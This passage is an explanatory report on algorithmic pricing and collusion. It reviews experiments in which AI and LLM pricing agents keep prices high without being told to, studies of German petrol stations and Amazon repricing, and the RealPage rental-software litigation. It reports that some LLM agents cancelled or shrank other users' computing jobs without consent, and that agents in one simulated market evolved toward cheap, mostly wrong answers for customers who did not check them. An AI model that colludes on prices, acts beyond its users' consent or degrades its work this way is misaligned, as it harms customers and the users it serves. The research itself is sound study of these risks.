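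The evidence on who profits is stronger. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The DeepSeek sellers attracted more customers and had a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers. Gemini held prices up and DeepSeek followed, so a regulator who looked for the seller with the most to gain would find DeepSeek rather than Gemini.

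This happened largely because the leaders became less likely to respond when a rival undercut them. In the first 30 periods, a Gemini or Claude seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next period about half the time. After period 30, a Gemini seller did so only 22% of the time and a Claude seller 18%. The early responses may have discouraged undercutting, but the later high prices depended more on inertia than on punishment. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

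### Two routes to collusion among AI traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied the question in financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated speculators use reinforcement learning to trade on private information about what an asset is worth. When one buys heavily, the price rises towards the asset's true value, leaving less profit for everyone. The speculators would earn more in total if they all traded cautiously, and they learned to do so without communicating.

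Dou and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. The first is punishment. If the price moves more than cautious trading would explain, the speculators trade aggressively for a while, which makes it costly for any of them to abandon caution. This works only if speculators can infer from prices what the others did. When many people trade for unrelated reasons, a sudden price move is weak evidence that a speculator abandoned caution.

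The second mechanism is biased learning, which noise makes stronger. Suppose a bold trade either earns 11 or loses 9 with equal probability, while a cautious trade always earns 0.5. The bold trade is better because it earns 1 on average. A program that tries it and earns 11 will keep trying it and correct its estimate, but one that loses 9 may stop making bold trades and never correct its estimate. If all the speculators share this bias, they all trade too cautiously and all profit from it.

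The second mechanism is a version of the poor-exploration objection to the Q-learning experiments, except that here the flawed learning persists because it is profitable. Regulators should therefore look for more than retaliation, since that search could uncover the first mechanism but would miss the second, in which the biased traders aren't threatening anyone.

### Selection among market agents

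Competition can also change behaviour by removing some agents and copying others, even if no agent learns anything. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave groups of 20 agents the same arithmetic problem each round for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

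In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for every wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. The agents didn't know these rules and had no memory of earlier rounds.

Accuracy began at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the first and fell to 10% in the second, where the average response also shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Agents in the second market that wrote out their working got more answers right but went bankrupt sooner, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. The surviving instructions included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

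Rewording alone could have caused some of these changes, so Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in this version rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could be chance. Some of the rise in the first market may have come from the rewording. The collapse in the second market is more convincing because it went against this trend.

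These agents depend on one another much less than two competing sellers do. They don't trade or communicate, and one agent's earnings don't depend on another's answers. They affect one another only through which agents' instructions get copied. The second market also depends on customers paying for answers without checking them. If customers checked, an agent that is right 10% of the time would soon go out of business.

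### One agent per user or one for everyone

In the pricing experiments, customers lose when the sellers' programs coordinate too well, but when agents share resources on behalf of different people, the users can lose because the agents coordinate badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served all the users. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers needed their changes merged before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

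The table gives results for two models. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the maximum possible value. The third shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic also rebooked the patient who lost their slot.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
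| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The reasons differed between settings. In the computing budget setting, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

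In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking in which one user had made a specific request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94–99% of completed team runs, another agent had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of runs.

More communication doesn't always improve results. At the clinic, for four of the five models, agents that couldn't message each other did at least as well as those that could, partly because they all had access to the same patient notes. Specific fixes worked better. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with Opus 5, 46% succeeded without any changes, compared with 73% when the ordering system made the agent read its messages first. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the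 success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams, because the single agent sees every request and can make all the decisions. A clinic or a research group could reasonably use a single agent. Competing firms would rarely let a shared agent see their private information and make their decisions, and if they let one set their prices, it could coordinate those prices as a cartel does.

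### From simulated to real markets

These experiments show that software can keep prices high without being told to collude, and that one agent's behaviour can change the outcome for all the others. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in business, because the simulated markets have fixed costs, a fixed number of sellers, and customers who never change how they shop. Real sellers also have managers who can override a price that looks wrong.

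Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Firms seldom disclose how such tools work, so the software is one of the largest unknowns. A cheap language model that sets every price from a short prompt may behave quite differently from a commercial product with price limits, demand forecasts and human supervision. Results vary so much between models and prompts that a finding about one product may not apply to another, or even to the next version of the same one.

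Simulations may also overstate or understate how often collusion fails. A firm can test several trained programs and keep the one that earns most, which would make successful collusion more common than in Frick's random sample. But most of the learning programs had trained against the same rival from the start, and a program that has learned to cooperate with one rival might start a price war with another.

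Researchers who study actual prices cannot rerun the market without the pricing software, so they have to estimate what would have happened.

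## Measured effects in petrol and online retail

German petrol stations gave economists an unusually good chance to estimate this. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government office, which passes the prices on to comparison apps and car navigation systems. Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to these stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price records to measure how stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, changed after they adopted the software.

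### Finding the stations that adopted software

No public record shows which stations bought the software or when, so Assad and colleagues looked for structural breaks, meaning sudden and lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, summarise its method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The researchers tracked four measures at each station: how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible break date and kept the one with the strongest evidence of a change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified.

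Every station has a week when the evidence of a change is strongest, even if it never bought any software, so some breaks will coincide by chance. The dates give some support to treating the breaks as signs of adoption, because most came in the summer of 2017, and vendors' promotional material suggests that the software became widely available then.

A harder problem is that neighbouring stations respond to each other's prices. If one station installs software and starts changing its price every hour, the manager across the road may react faster and more often by hand, and the test could count both stations as adopters. Some markets that seem to have two programs may therefore have only one.

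### Using headquarters' decisions

Comparing adopters with non-adopters could mislead even if the list of adopters were perfect. A station that is losing customers to a new rival might buy software in response, and its margins might fall because of the rival. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other link to its margins. They chose adoption by the station's brand, such as Shell or Aral, because headquarters can subsidise the software or train staff to use it. Headquarters' decisions aren't public either, so the researchers measured brand adoption by the share of the brand's stations that had adopted.

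Suppose, for example, that 60% of brand X's stations adopt and only 10% of brand Y's do, and X's average margin then rises by half a cent a litre more than Y's. If adoption explains the whole difference, each adopting station gained 0.5/(0.6 − 0.1), or 1 cent a litre. Local problems at any one station hardly affect this calculation.

With this method, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. The estimate would be wrong if the brands that promoted the software also made other changes to their pricing policy at the same time. In the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used local broadband quality as an alternative instrument, since the software needs a fast connection, and found similar but somewhat larger effects. Broadband quality doesn't depend on a brand's policy, so this result makes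 that error less likely.

### Margins rose only where every station adopted

The average hides large differences between local markets.

| Stations in the local market | Stations that adopted | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No increase |
| Two or three | Some | No increase |
| Two or three | All | Almost 40% higher than where none adopted |

In the working paper, a rise of 38% in two-station markets came to 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

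The software did not raise margins at stations without rivals, or at stations that adopted it when their competitor had not. Both groups should have gained if the software worked only by forecasting demand or tracking costs better. Their failure to gain suggests that the increase elsewhere came from how the stations' pricing interacted. The working paper counted a station as a monopolist if it was the only one in its postcode, but some of these stations must have had rivals just across the boundary. Misclassifying them would make monopolists look more like other stations, so the true difference may be larger.

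The result doesn't fit Brown and MacKay's model of unequal speed very well, because in that model a single fast firm is enough to raise both firms' prices. But speed alone raised prices by only 2% to 7% in the running example, an increase that a study like this might miss. Brown and MacKay suggest that the German stations either were colluding or had both committed to pricing rules.

Assad and colleagues also found that once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In two-station markets, the more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one, according to the working paper. If a rival matches every cut immediately, a cut wins few customers. Part of the faster reaction comes from the method, which used reaction speed as one sign of adoption,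 but that wouldn't explain why stations treated cuts and rises differently.

The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. A 2020 draft by Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by 9% on average, and by 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. By January 2021, a revised version put the second figure at 38%. It used three signs of adoption instead of four and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. In all versions, margins rose only at stations with local rivals, and only when those rivals adopted too.

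### The year before margins rose

In the working paper, margins didn't start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs were gradually learning to collude, as the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues did in simulations.

Other explanations fit the delay too. Vendors say they first train their software on past prices and sales, so unlike the simulated programs, it wouldn't have started from nothing. A vendor may have released a better version in 2018. Station managers may also have overridden the software at first, although vendors say most customers let it run by itself.

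The firms may also have needed time to understand each other. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol sellers who could signal to one another through prices on a shared information platform. They spent three years on experiments and price wars before settling on a pattern that steadily raised profits for all of them. People can evidently take longer than a year to reach such an arrangement.

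The German price records end in December 2018, so a market that adopted the software in mid-2017 has only about six months of data after the delay. That is little time to distinguish learning by the software from anything else that changed in late 2018.

### Limiting how often stations raise prices

If fast reactions help keep prices high, a regulator might try to slow them. Since 1 April 2026, Germany has allowed petrol stations only one price rise a day, at noon. The rule replaced a daily pattern of seven or eight price spikes, according to *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026), a summary from DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf. DICE and the research institute ZEW compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while the effect on diesel wasn't statistically significant.

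A station that sets its noon price too low can't raise it until the next day, so it has a reason to start high and cut later. The rule also doesn't stop stations from matching each other's cuts, which Assad and colleagues found happening in markets where every station had software.

It is too early to say that the rule failed. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) found that the effect was strongest at the start and then weakened. A war had made oil prices volatile, and pump prices often lag behind wholesale prices, so a four-week before-and-after comparison could easily include some price changes that the rule didn't cause. The study didn't distinguish stations with pricing software from those without it.

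### How fast online retailers react

Researchers can track how online retailers react to one another hour by hour. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. The results list the retailers only by letter. The last column of the table compares prices for identical products.

| Retailer | When it can change prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price relative to retailer A |
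|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | 37% | – |
| B | Within the hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Daily, early in the morning | 1% | 10% higher |
| D | Weekly, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly, early on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

The weekly schedules made it possible to test whether retailers reacted to one another's price changes. Retailer D could change the price of each product every Sunday but usually left it alone. Brown and MacKay compared the weeks when D changed a product's price with the weeks when it didn't. After a change by D, retailer A made 0.77 more price changes to the same product over the next three days than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13%. Retailer B made 0.32 more, an increase of 34%. Both A and B also reacted to price changes by retailer E.

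A common cause, such as a rise in the manufacturer's price, would normally lead the fastest retailers to change their prices first. But A and B didn't change prices more often in the two days before D's changes, so they were probably reacting to D. These reactions took two or three days to build up, which is slow for retailers that can reprice within the hour. The test counts price changes regardless of direction, so it doesn't show by itself that A and B cut their prices when D did.

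The link between speed and price levels is weaker evidence. Faster retailers charged less, as the model predicts, but Brown and MacKay compared only five companies, and their results don't show what happens when one becomes faster. Two of the five were drugstore chains, which may charge more because their customers value convenience. In the running example, the slow firm's price was only 5% above the fast firm's, while the weekly retailers in the study charged about 30% more than retailer A.

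Brown and MacKay also fitted their model to these prices and simulated all five retailers setting prices simultaneously. They concluded that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures depend on the model correctly explaining why the retailers' prices differ.

### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Smaller sellers on Amazon can rent repricing software that follows simple rules. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff used data from a company that provides this software to study what happened when sellers switched it on. Amazon assigns the Buy Box, the part of a product page with the main purchase button, to one seller at a time. If a rival cuts its price by 1%, a seller can lose more than half of its Buy Box demand.

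Musolff estimated how the effect developed for about 27,000 offers. He measured price changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

| Change since before the software started | Same day | After 15 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's own price | −7% | −13% | −17% |
| Lowest price for the product | 0% | −5% | −10% |
| Seller's share of time in the Buy Box | +6 points | +11 points | +9 points |

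The seller's own price fell as soon as the software started. It hadn't been falling in the two weeks before, so the drop is unlikely to be part of an existing trend. The lowest price hardly moved at first, so the software was initially only closing the gap to cheaper rivals. The lowest price then fell over the next two months, as one would expect if rivals were cutting their prices in response.

Sellers don't necessarily profit from using pricing software. For about 4,000 offers, Musolff also had data on sales and costs, and both sales and profits appeared to decline after the software started. But sellers who report their costs to a software company may be unusual, and the fall in prices in this group was too small to be statistically significant.

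To avoid price wars, most of the repricing tools that Musolff examined also offer a resetting rule. It undercuts rivals until the price reaches a floor, then returns to a high price to encourage them to raise theirs. For example, one seller might always charge 50 cents less than its rival, down to a minimum of $10, while the rival also undercuts by 50 cents but returns to $20 whenever its price would fall below $14.

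1. The rival jumps to $20.
2. The undercutting program notices the higher price and moves up to $19.50.
3. The two programs undercut each other in small steps until the price reaches $14.
4. The rival jumps to $20 again.

The price then averages about $17, whereas two undercutting programs with the same $10 minimum would stay at $10. The undercutting program follows the price up because its rule is to stay 50 cents below the other seller's price, and neither seller punishes the other.

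Some tools time their price resets to lose as few sales as possible. One raises the price to its maximum during the hours that have had the fewest sales. Another, called "Yo-Yo", can be set to charge the maximum for 20 minutes out of every 180.

Rivals followed these increases. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that the Buy Box price was about 3% higher 30 days after a seller started resetting, 8% higher after 90 days, and eventually 11.4% higher. If this rise followed the 10% fall from undercutting, the price would end up roughly where it began. The effects were weaker and less clear in crowded markets.

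Musolff's model predicts that prices in such a cycle will average the monopoly price, but only when one seller undercuts and the other resets. If both sellers' programs undercut, or both reset, the price falls to cost. When several programs undercut, no cycle forms, because they keep reacting to one another even when another seller raises the price.

Price cycles were also rare in the data, even though Musolff looked at products where at least one seller used repricing software. His strict detection rule required at least four cycles in a row, with seven or more price cuts in each. By that rule, exactly one seller's price was cycling 1.49% of the time. But when at least one was cycling, there was a 35% chance that a second was too. Overlaps would be far less common if sellers cycled independently, so this is good evidence that the cycles come from programs reacting to each other.

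### When software lowers prices

Software can make products cheaper by lowering sellers' advertising bids as well as by undercutting rivals. Sellers on Amazon bid for advertising slots at the top of the search results, and they pass some of the cost on to customers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning to choose both a price and a bid. When most shoppers looked at only the first few results, the programs learned to bid less, which reduced the sellers' costs, and prices settled below the competitive level. The sellers were still coordinating, but this mainly reduced the platform's advertising revenue. In the simulation, the platform could gain as well, because it earned more commission from the extra sales.

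Zhao and Berman then looked for this pattern among about 2 million Amazon products from more than 2,000 searches. They had no list of sellers with pricing software, so they estimated its use from how sellers' prices moved together over time, a method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2016. They estimated that around a third of Amazon sellers use such software, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Wider use of the software was associated with lower prices in categories where shoppers considered few products, and with higher prices where they compared more.

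This comparison is less convincing than the German one, because prices can move together when sellers share a wholesaler, even if none of them uses pricing software. The product categories may also differ in other ways that affect prices. But the findings give a reason to expect different effects for toothpaste, which people often buy from the first results they see, and electronics, which they compare more carefully.

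Retailers may also make little use of their ability to change prices quickly. Brown and MacKay's retailer C could reprice everything each morning but changed the prices of only about one product in a hundred. Walmart estimates that digital shelf labels cut the time needed to update 120,000 prices from two days to a few minutes. Yet TechSpot's *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing* reports that shops with such labels hardly ever raised prices to exploit sudden demand. That study looked for surge pricing, though, so it doesn't show whether the shops reacted faster to competitors.

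### What price records can't separate

Price cycles are easy to spot, but other kinds of interaction are harder to detect. Musolff points out that two sellers who match each other's prices may quickly settle at the monopoly price. Their prices would then be stable and equal, much as they would be under strong competition. Researchers need reliable cost data to distinguish monopoly pricing from competition. Economists can calculate margins in petrol because wholesale prices are public, but such data are rare in other markets.

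Price records also don't show whose software a seller uses. In a German town where every station adopted pricing software, the stations might have bought competing products that learned to avoid price wars, or the same product from one vendor. A shared vendor could have given them all the same rule or combined their data, making it the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Prices could be the same in both cases, but a regulator would have to deal with the stations' separate programs in the first and with the vendor in the second. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software.

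In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it had used a secret algorithm to find products whose prices rivals tended to match, then raised its own prices for those products and kept them high once the rivals had followed. Amazon denies the allegations, and the case is ongoing.

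## Rental pricing software and the pooling of landlords' data

In US rental housing, unlike the German petrol market, researchers and courts know which company supplies most of the pricing software. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords who compete for the same tenants, and the company estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for such software. Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, and the US Justice Department and a group of states followed in 2024. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage their private records knowing that its software would use them to price rivals' apartments, which would make RealPage the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

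### From private records to a recommended rent

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) includes the government's amended complaint, which describes the software in detail. Its claims are allegations, though many draw on RealPage's documents and on testimony from landlords' employees.

RealPage sold three pricing products. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), pooled landlords' records. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in 2017, relied mainly on information each landlord entered about its competitors.

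Users of YieldStar and AIRM supplied new data every night on the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length and status of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. The two products priced about 3 million apartments, but RealPage also drew on records from its other products, which covered more than 16 million. A landlord that used one of those other products but set its rents by hand could therefore still affect the rents recommended to its rivals.

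The government alleges that AIRM turned these records into rents in five steps:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained its models of supply and demand on millions of leases and applications. It then applied what the models had learned to clients across the country.
2. For each floor plan, such as one-bedroom flats, the software picked similar buildings nearby and calculated the range of rents their tenants paid.
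3. It forecast the building's vacancies and applications and checked whether leasing was on track.
4. If leasing was off track or rivals' rents had moved, it recommended a new rent. It used rivals' leases to estimate how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each price.
5. After a manager had accepted or changed the recommendation, the software priced each apartment and lease length. For most users, this step took account of when rivals' leases would expire, even if the manager had rejected the recommendation.

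Step 1 uses training data and the rest use runtime data, a distinction that later shaped the settlement.

Step 4 could create a feedback loop. Suppose rents at similar buildings range from $1,500 to $2,000 and a building charges $1,700, or 40% of the way up. If the others raise their rents by 2%, the range becomes $1,530 to $2,040, and the building must also raise its rent by 2%, to $1,734, to keep its position. If every building followed only this rule, the loop gain would be one, so an increase would never die out. A RealPage executive testified that landlords using the software would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

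The full program also responds to a building's own vacancies, which weakens the loop. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) note in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that RealPage has described a property's own supply and demand as much more important than a competitor's rents.

### Features that discouraged price cuts

The government also alleges that several features made rents more likely to rise than fall.

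| Feature | How it allegedly worked |
|---|---|
| Hard floor | The software never recommended less than the lowest rent in the range for similar buildings, but it could exceed the highest |
| Revenue protection | If too few tenants were likely to come, it aimed to fill fewer apartments instead of cutting the rent to attract more |
| Sold-out mode | Once a floor plan reached its target occupancy, it recommended the highest rent that competitors charged |
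| Governor | It adopted a new price that would increase revenue, but kept to the recent average when the best available price would bring in less than the day before |
| Lease expiry management | It charged more for leases that would end when many others did, but never less for those ending at quiet times |

Suppose a building has ten empty apartments, and the software predicts that only seven will be rented at the minimum rent of $1,500. Revenue protection would lower the target to seven and look for the highest rent that seven tenants would pay. One landlord who saw that rents weren't falling despite many vacancies told RealPage that "something in your model is broken".

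Rejecting a recommendation took more work than accepting it. A manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to justify each rejection in writing. A RealPage adviser could also take a disagreement to the manager's boss. An auto-accept setting approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week by default.

Even so, from 2017 to mid-2023 landlords set only 40–50% of rents for new leases within 1% of the recommendation. The government points out that more than 85% were within 5%, but this is weak evidence that the software influenced rents. On a $1,750 apartment, 5% is about $88, and a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often fall within that margin.

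### What the court records establish

The records are good evidence of how RealPage designed its software and what its customers understood. A revenue manager at Greystar, the largest US landlord, testified that she knew competitors' data went into a single pool. A prospective client told RealPage that using other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing".

The quotations are much weaker evidence of the software's effect on rents. Prosecutors chose them, and one landlord's report that it raised rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar doesn't show what it would have charged without the software. Landlords also coordinated in person. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about fifteen minutes telling each other their plans for renewal increases and discounts. If rents then rose together, the meeting could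 have caused this as easily as the software.

The government's allegations against RealPage never went to trial. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Justice Department also reportedly opened a criminal investigation but closed it without action. ProPublica reported that RealPage settled the civil case in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, and the company described the required changes as "already made or planned". A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026).

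Landlords have been settling the federal case separately. Greystar settled in August 2025, also without admitting wrongdoing, and Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports a consent judgment for a second landlord.

The renters' own lawsuit, in Tennessee, named RealPage and about 50 owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). In October 2026 the court gave final approval to settlements in which dozens of landlords agreed to pay about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The judge found the terms fair to renters without deciding whether the landlords had fixed prices. Both sides were bargaining over an uncertain outcome, so the amount doesn't measure the harm to renters.

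### Testing for efficiency and coordination

Pricing software can raise a landlord's profit by responding faster to the market or by coordinating rents with rivals. Both would raise rents and vacancies in a boom, so Calder-Wang and Kim distinguish them by looking at a recession. In a recession, a landlord that responds faster would cut rents sooner and fill more apartments, while coordinating landlords would keep rents higher and have more vacancies.

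The researchers used yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By the end of that period, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They searched archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies used which pricing software. About a quarter of the buildings had adopted such software by 2019.

From 2008 to 2010, during and just after the financial crisis, buildings with the software charged less and had fewer vacancies than similar buildings without it. From 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. This pattern supports RealPage's defence and is hard to reconcile with the claim that its software resisted price cuts. But many of the complaint's examples date from 2020 to 2023, after RealPage had launched AIRM, so RealPage and the complaint could each be right about a different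 version of the software.

The evidence for coordination comes from comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Strong local demand would have raised rents but reduced vacancies. The share of buildings using the other company's software made no significant difference.

Higher costs could still explain that pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also built a model of how renters choose homes in ten cities. In the model, each owner using the software maximises

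*own profit + τ × (profits of other owners using the same software)*,

where τ is 0 if owners act independently and 1 if they maximise joint profit. Nobody observes what it costs an owner to supply an apartment, but the model makes it possible to infer this. It predicts how far rent should exceed cost for each value of τ, and subtracting that markup from the actual rent leaves an implied cost. If the model is right, the implied costs shouldn't vary with factors that affect only markups.

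In this test, a model in which landlords maximize joint profit fits better than one in which they price independently, both for users of YieldStar and, separately, for users of LRO before RealPage bought it. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. Their test only compares how well the two models fit, though, and they stress that they didn't observe any act of coordination.

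The LRO result matters because that software didn't depend on a pool of private records. If its users did coordinate, a common pricing method may have been enough, or landlords may have exchanged figures directly and entered them into the software. Limits on RealPage's data pool would do little to prevent either kind of coordination.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent in affected buildings in 2019. They put the total at $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for each of the 4.2 million apartments they count comes to $1.26 billion.

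The effect is probably small because few tenants who leave one coordinating landlord move to another. In the model, 79% of households that leave a building in the dataset move to a rental outside the dataset. Software users have about a third of the apartments in the dataset, so roughly 7% of departing households would move to another user's building. According to PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol also argue that nearly full buildings gain less from coordination because they can't take many of a rival's tenants.

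Higher markups might come from sharing information about demand, as in Vives's models, rather than from coordination. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two effects, but its preliminary abstract reports no results.

After RealPage bought LRO, one company supplied over 95% of the pricing software users in the dataset. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant change in rents or occupancy in the following year. However, RealPage kept the two products separate, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when landlords start sharing a program. City bans and the 2026 settlement could provide better tests if researchers can find similar, unaffected buildings for comparison.

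### The White House estimate

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gives a much higher figure of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and a total of $3.8 billion for 2023. The Council, which advises the US president, assumed that landlords using the same software were coordinating and calculated what this would cost, so its estimate isn't separate evidence that they did. Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reported that RealPage complained the Council had never contacted it.

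The calculation depends on elasticity, the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising rent 1%. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses elasticities of 4.79 for one building and 1.93 for all buildings together, both from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. The Council assumed that a group's elasticity falls in a straight line from the first figure to the second as more apartments use the same software. In standard pricing theory, the most profitable markup, as a share of rent, is 1 divided by the elasticity. If 20% of apartments use one program, their joint elasticity is 4.22, and their markup rises from 20.9% of rent to 23.7%.

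Calder-Wang and Kim's newer figures, 3.26 and 1.30, raise the calculated increase from 2.8% of rent to 4.2%, so updating the Council's method would move its estimate even further from the pair's $25. The method is more likely to be the source of error, because a straight line ignores where departing tenants go. But the Council also left out landlords without the software, who tend to raise their rents when competitors do, so it considered its total a lower bound.

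### Which links the settlement cuts

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which last seven years unless the government ends them after four. A monitor checks compliance for at least the first three years.

| Term | Link it cuts | Links it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No rival's nonpublic data at runtime | A landlord's actual rents, discounts and future vacancies can't directly change a rival's recommendation | Advertised rents and other public data, plus two narrow exceptions |
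| Training on nonpublic data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Recent events at one building can't change the model | Older records from many landlords still shape one model |
| No geographic effects narrower than a state, or than the whole country for future models | The model can't use pooled private records to learn how renters in one city behave | Statewide patterns in current models, and local patterns in public data |
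| No market surveys, and no talk of pricing strategy at RealPage's meetings | RealPage can't collect or pass on landlords' private plans this way | Landlords' contacts outside RealPage |

One exception at runtime lets RealPage use records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area when a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building. The other allows limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024.

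Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment for $1,800 a month but offers one month free on a year's lease, so the tenant's rent averages $1,650 a month. If only the $1,800 is public, a rival's software can use only that figure. Landlords can then compete through private discounts that rivals' programs won't detect. Their prices still depend on each other's advertised rents, as those of ordinary competitors do.

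The age limit on training data greatly slows the effect of one landlord's data on another's recommendations, but doesn't end it. A rent increase in one building's private records can no longer change another building's recommendation overnight. RealPage also can't train on private rents, except in one model that predicts whether tenants will renew.

The settlement also changes the features that discouraged price cuts. RealPage can't artificially reduce the target number of leases, and sold-out mode can't use competitors' data. Recommendations must be able to fall below the market range by the same percentage as they can rise above it, and each landlord chooses that percentage. Landlords also set their own limits for auto-accept.

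### Criticism of the federal terms

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition, argues that RealPage can still give every landlord the same pricing rules. For example, it could recommend a 20% rise to all its clients in a city, and each might feel safe raising rents by 10% because its rivals had probably received the same advice. This would require no private data. But each landlord would still be tempted to charge less than its rivals to fill its apartments, and in Harrington's model of software that firms adopt independently, average prices don't rise. The institute's objection is stronger if landlords have an understanding that they will follow the advice, because the settlement lets them keep using the software that provides it.

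The Institute objects that RealPage can combine old private records with current local data from public sources, such as the property website Zillow. It also objects that a landlord can find out a competitor's private plans and enter them into the software. The Justice Department explains that RealPage can't share such information with other landlords, but the Institute reads the terms as allowing the software to use it in recommendations for the landlord who entered it.

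A third objection concerns the definition of a "subject property". If the term means the one building that the software is pricing, the software can't use any other owner's private data. If it means all buildings that use the software, RealPage could keep pooling its clients' data and would have to exclude only everyone else's. The Institute thinks the first reading is probably correct, and only that reading fits the Justice Department's explanation, but the Institute still asked the department to amend the wording. After considering eight comments, the department continued to support the settlement in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026).

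### What courts count as a link between rivals

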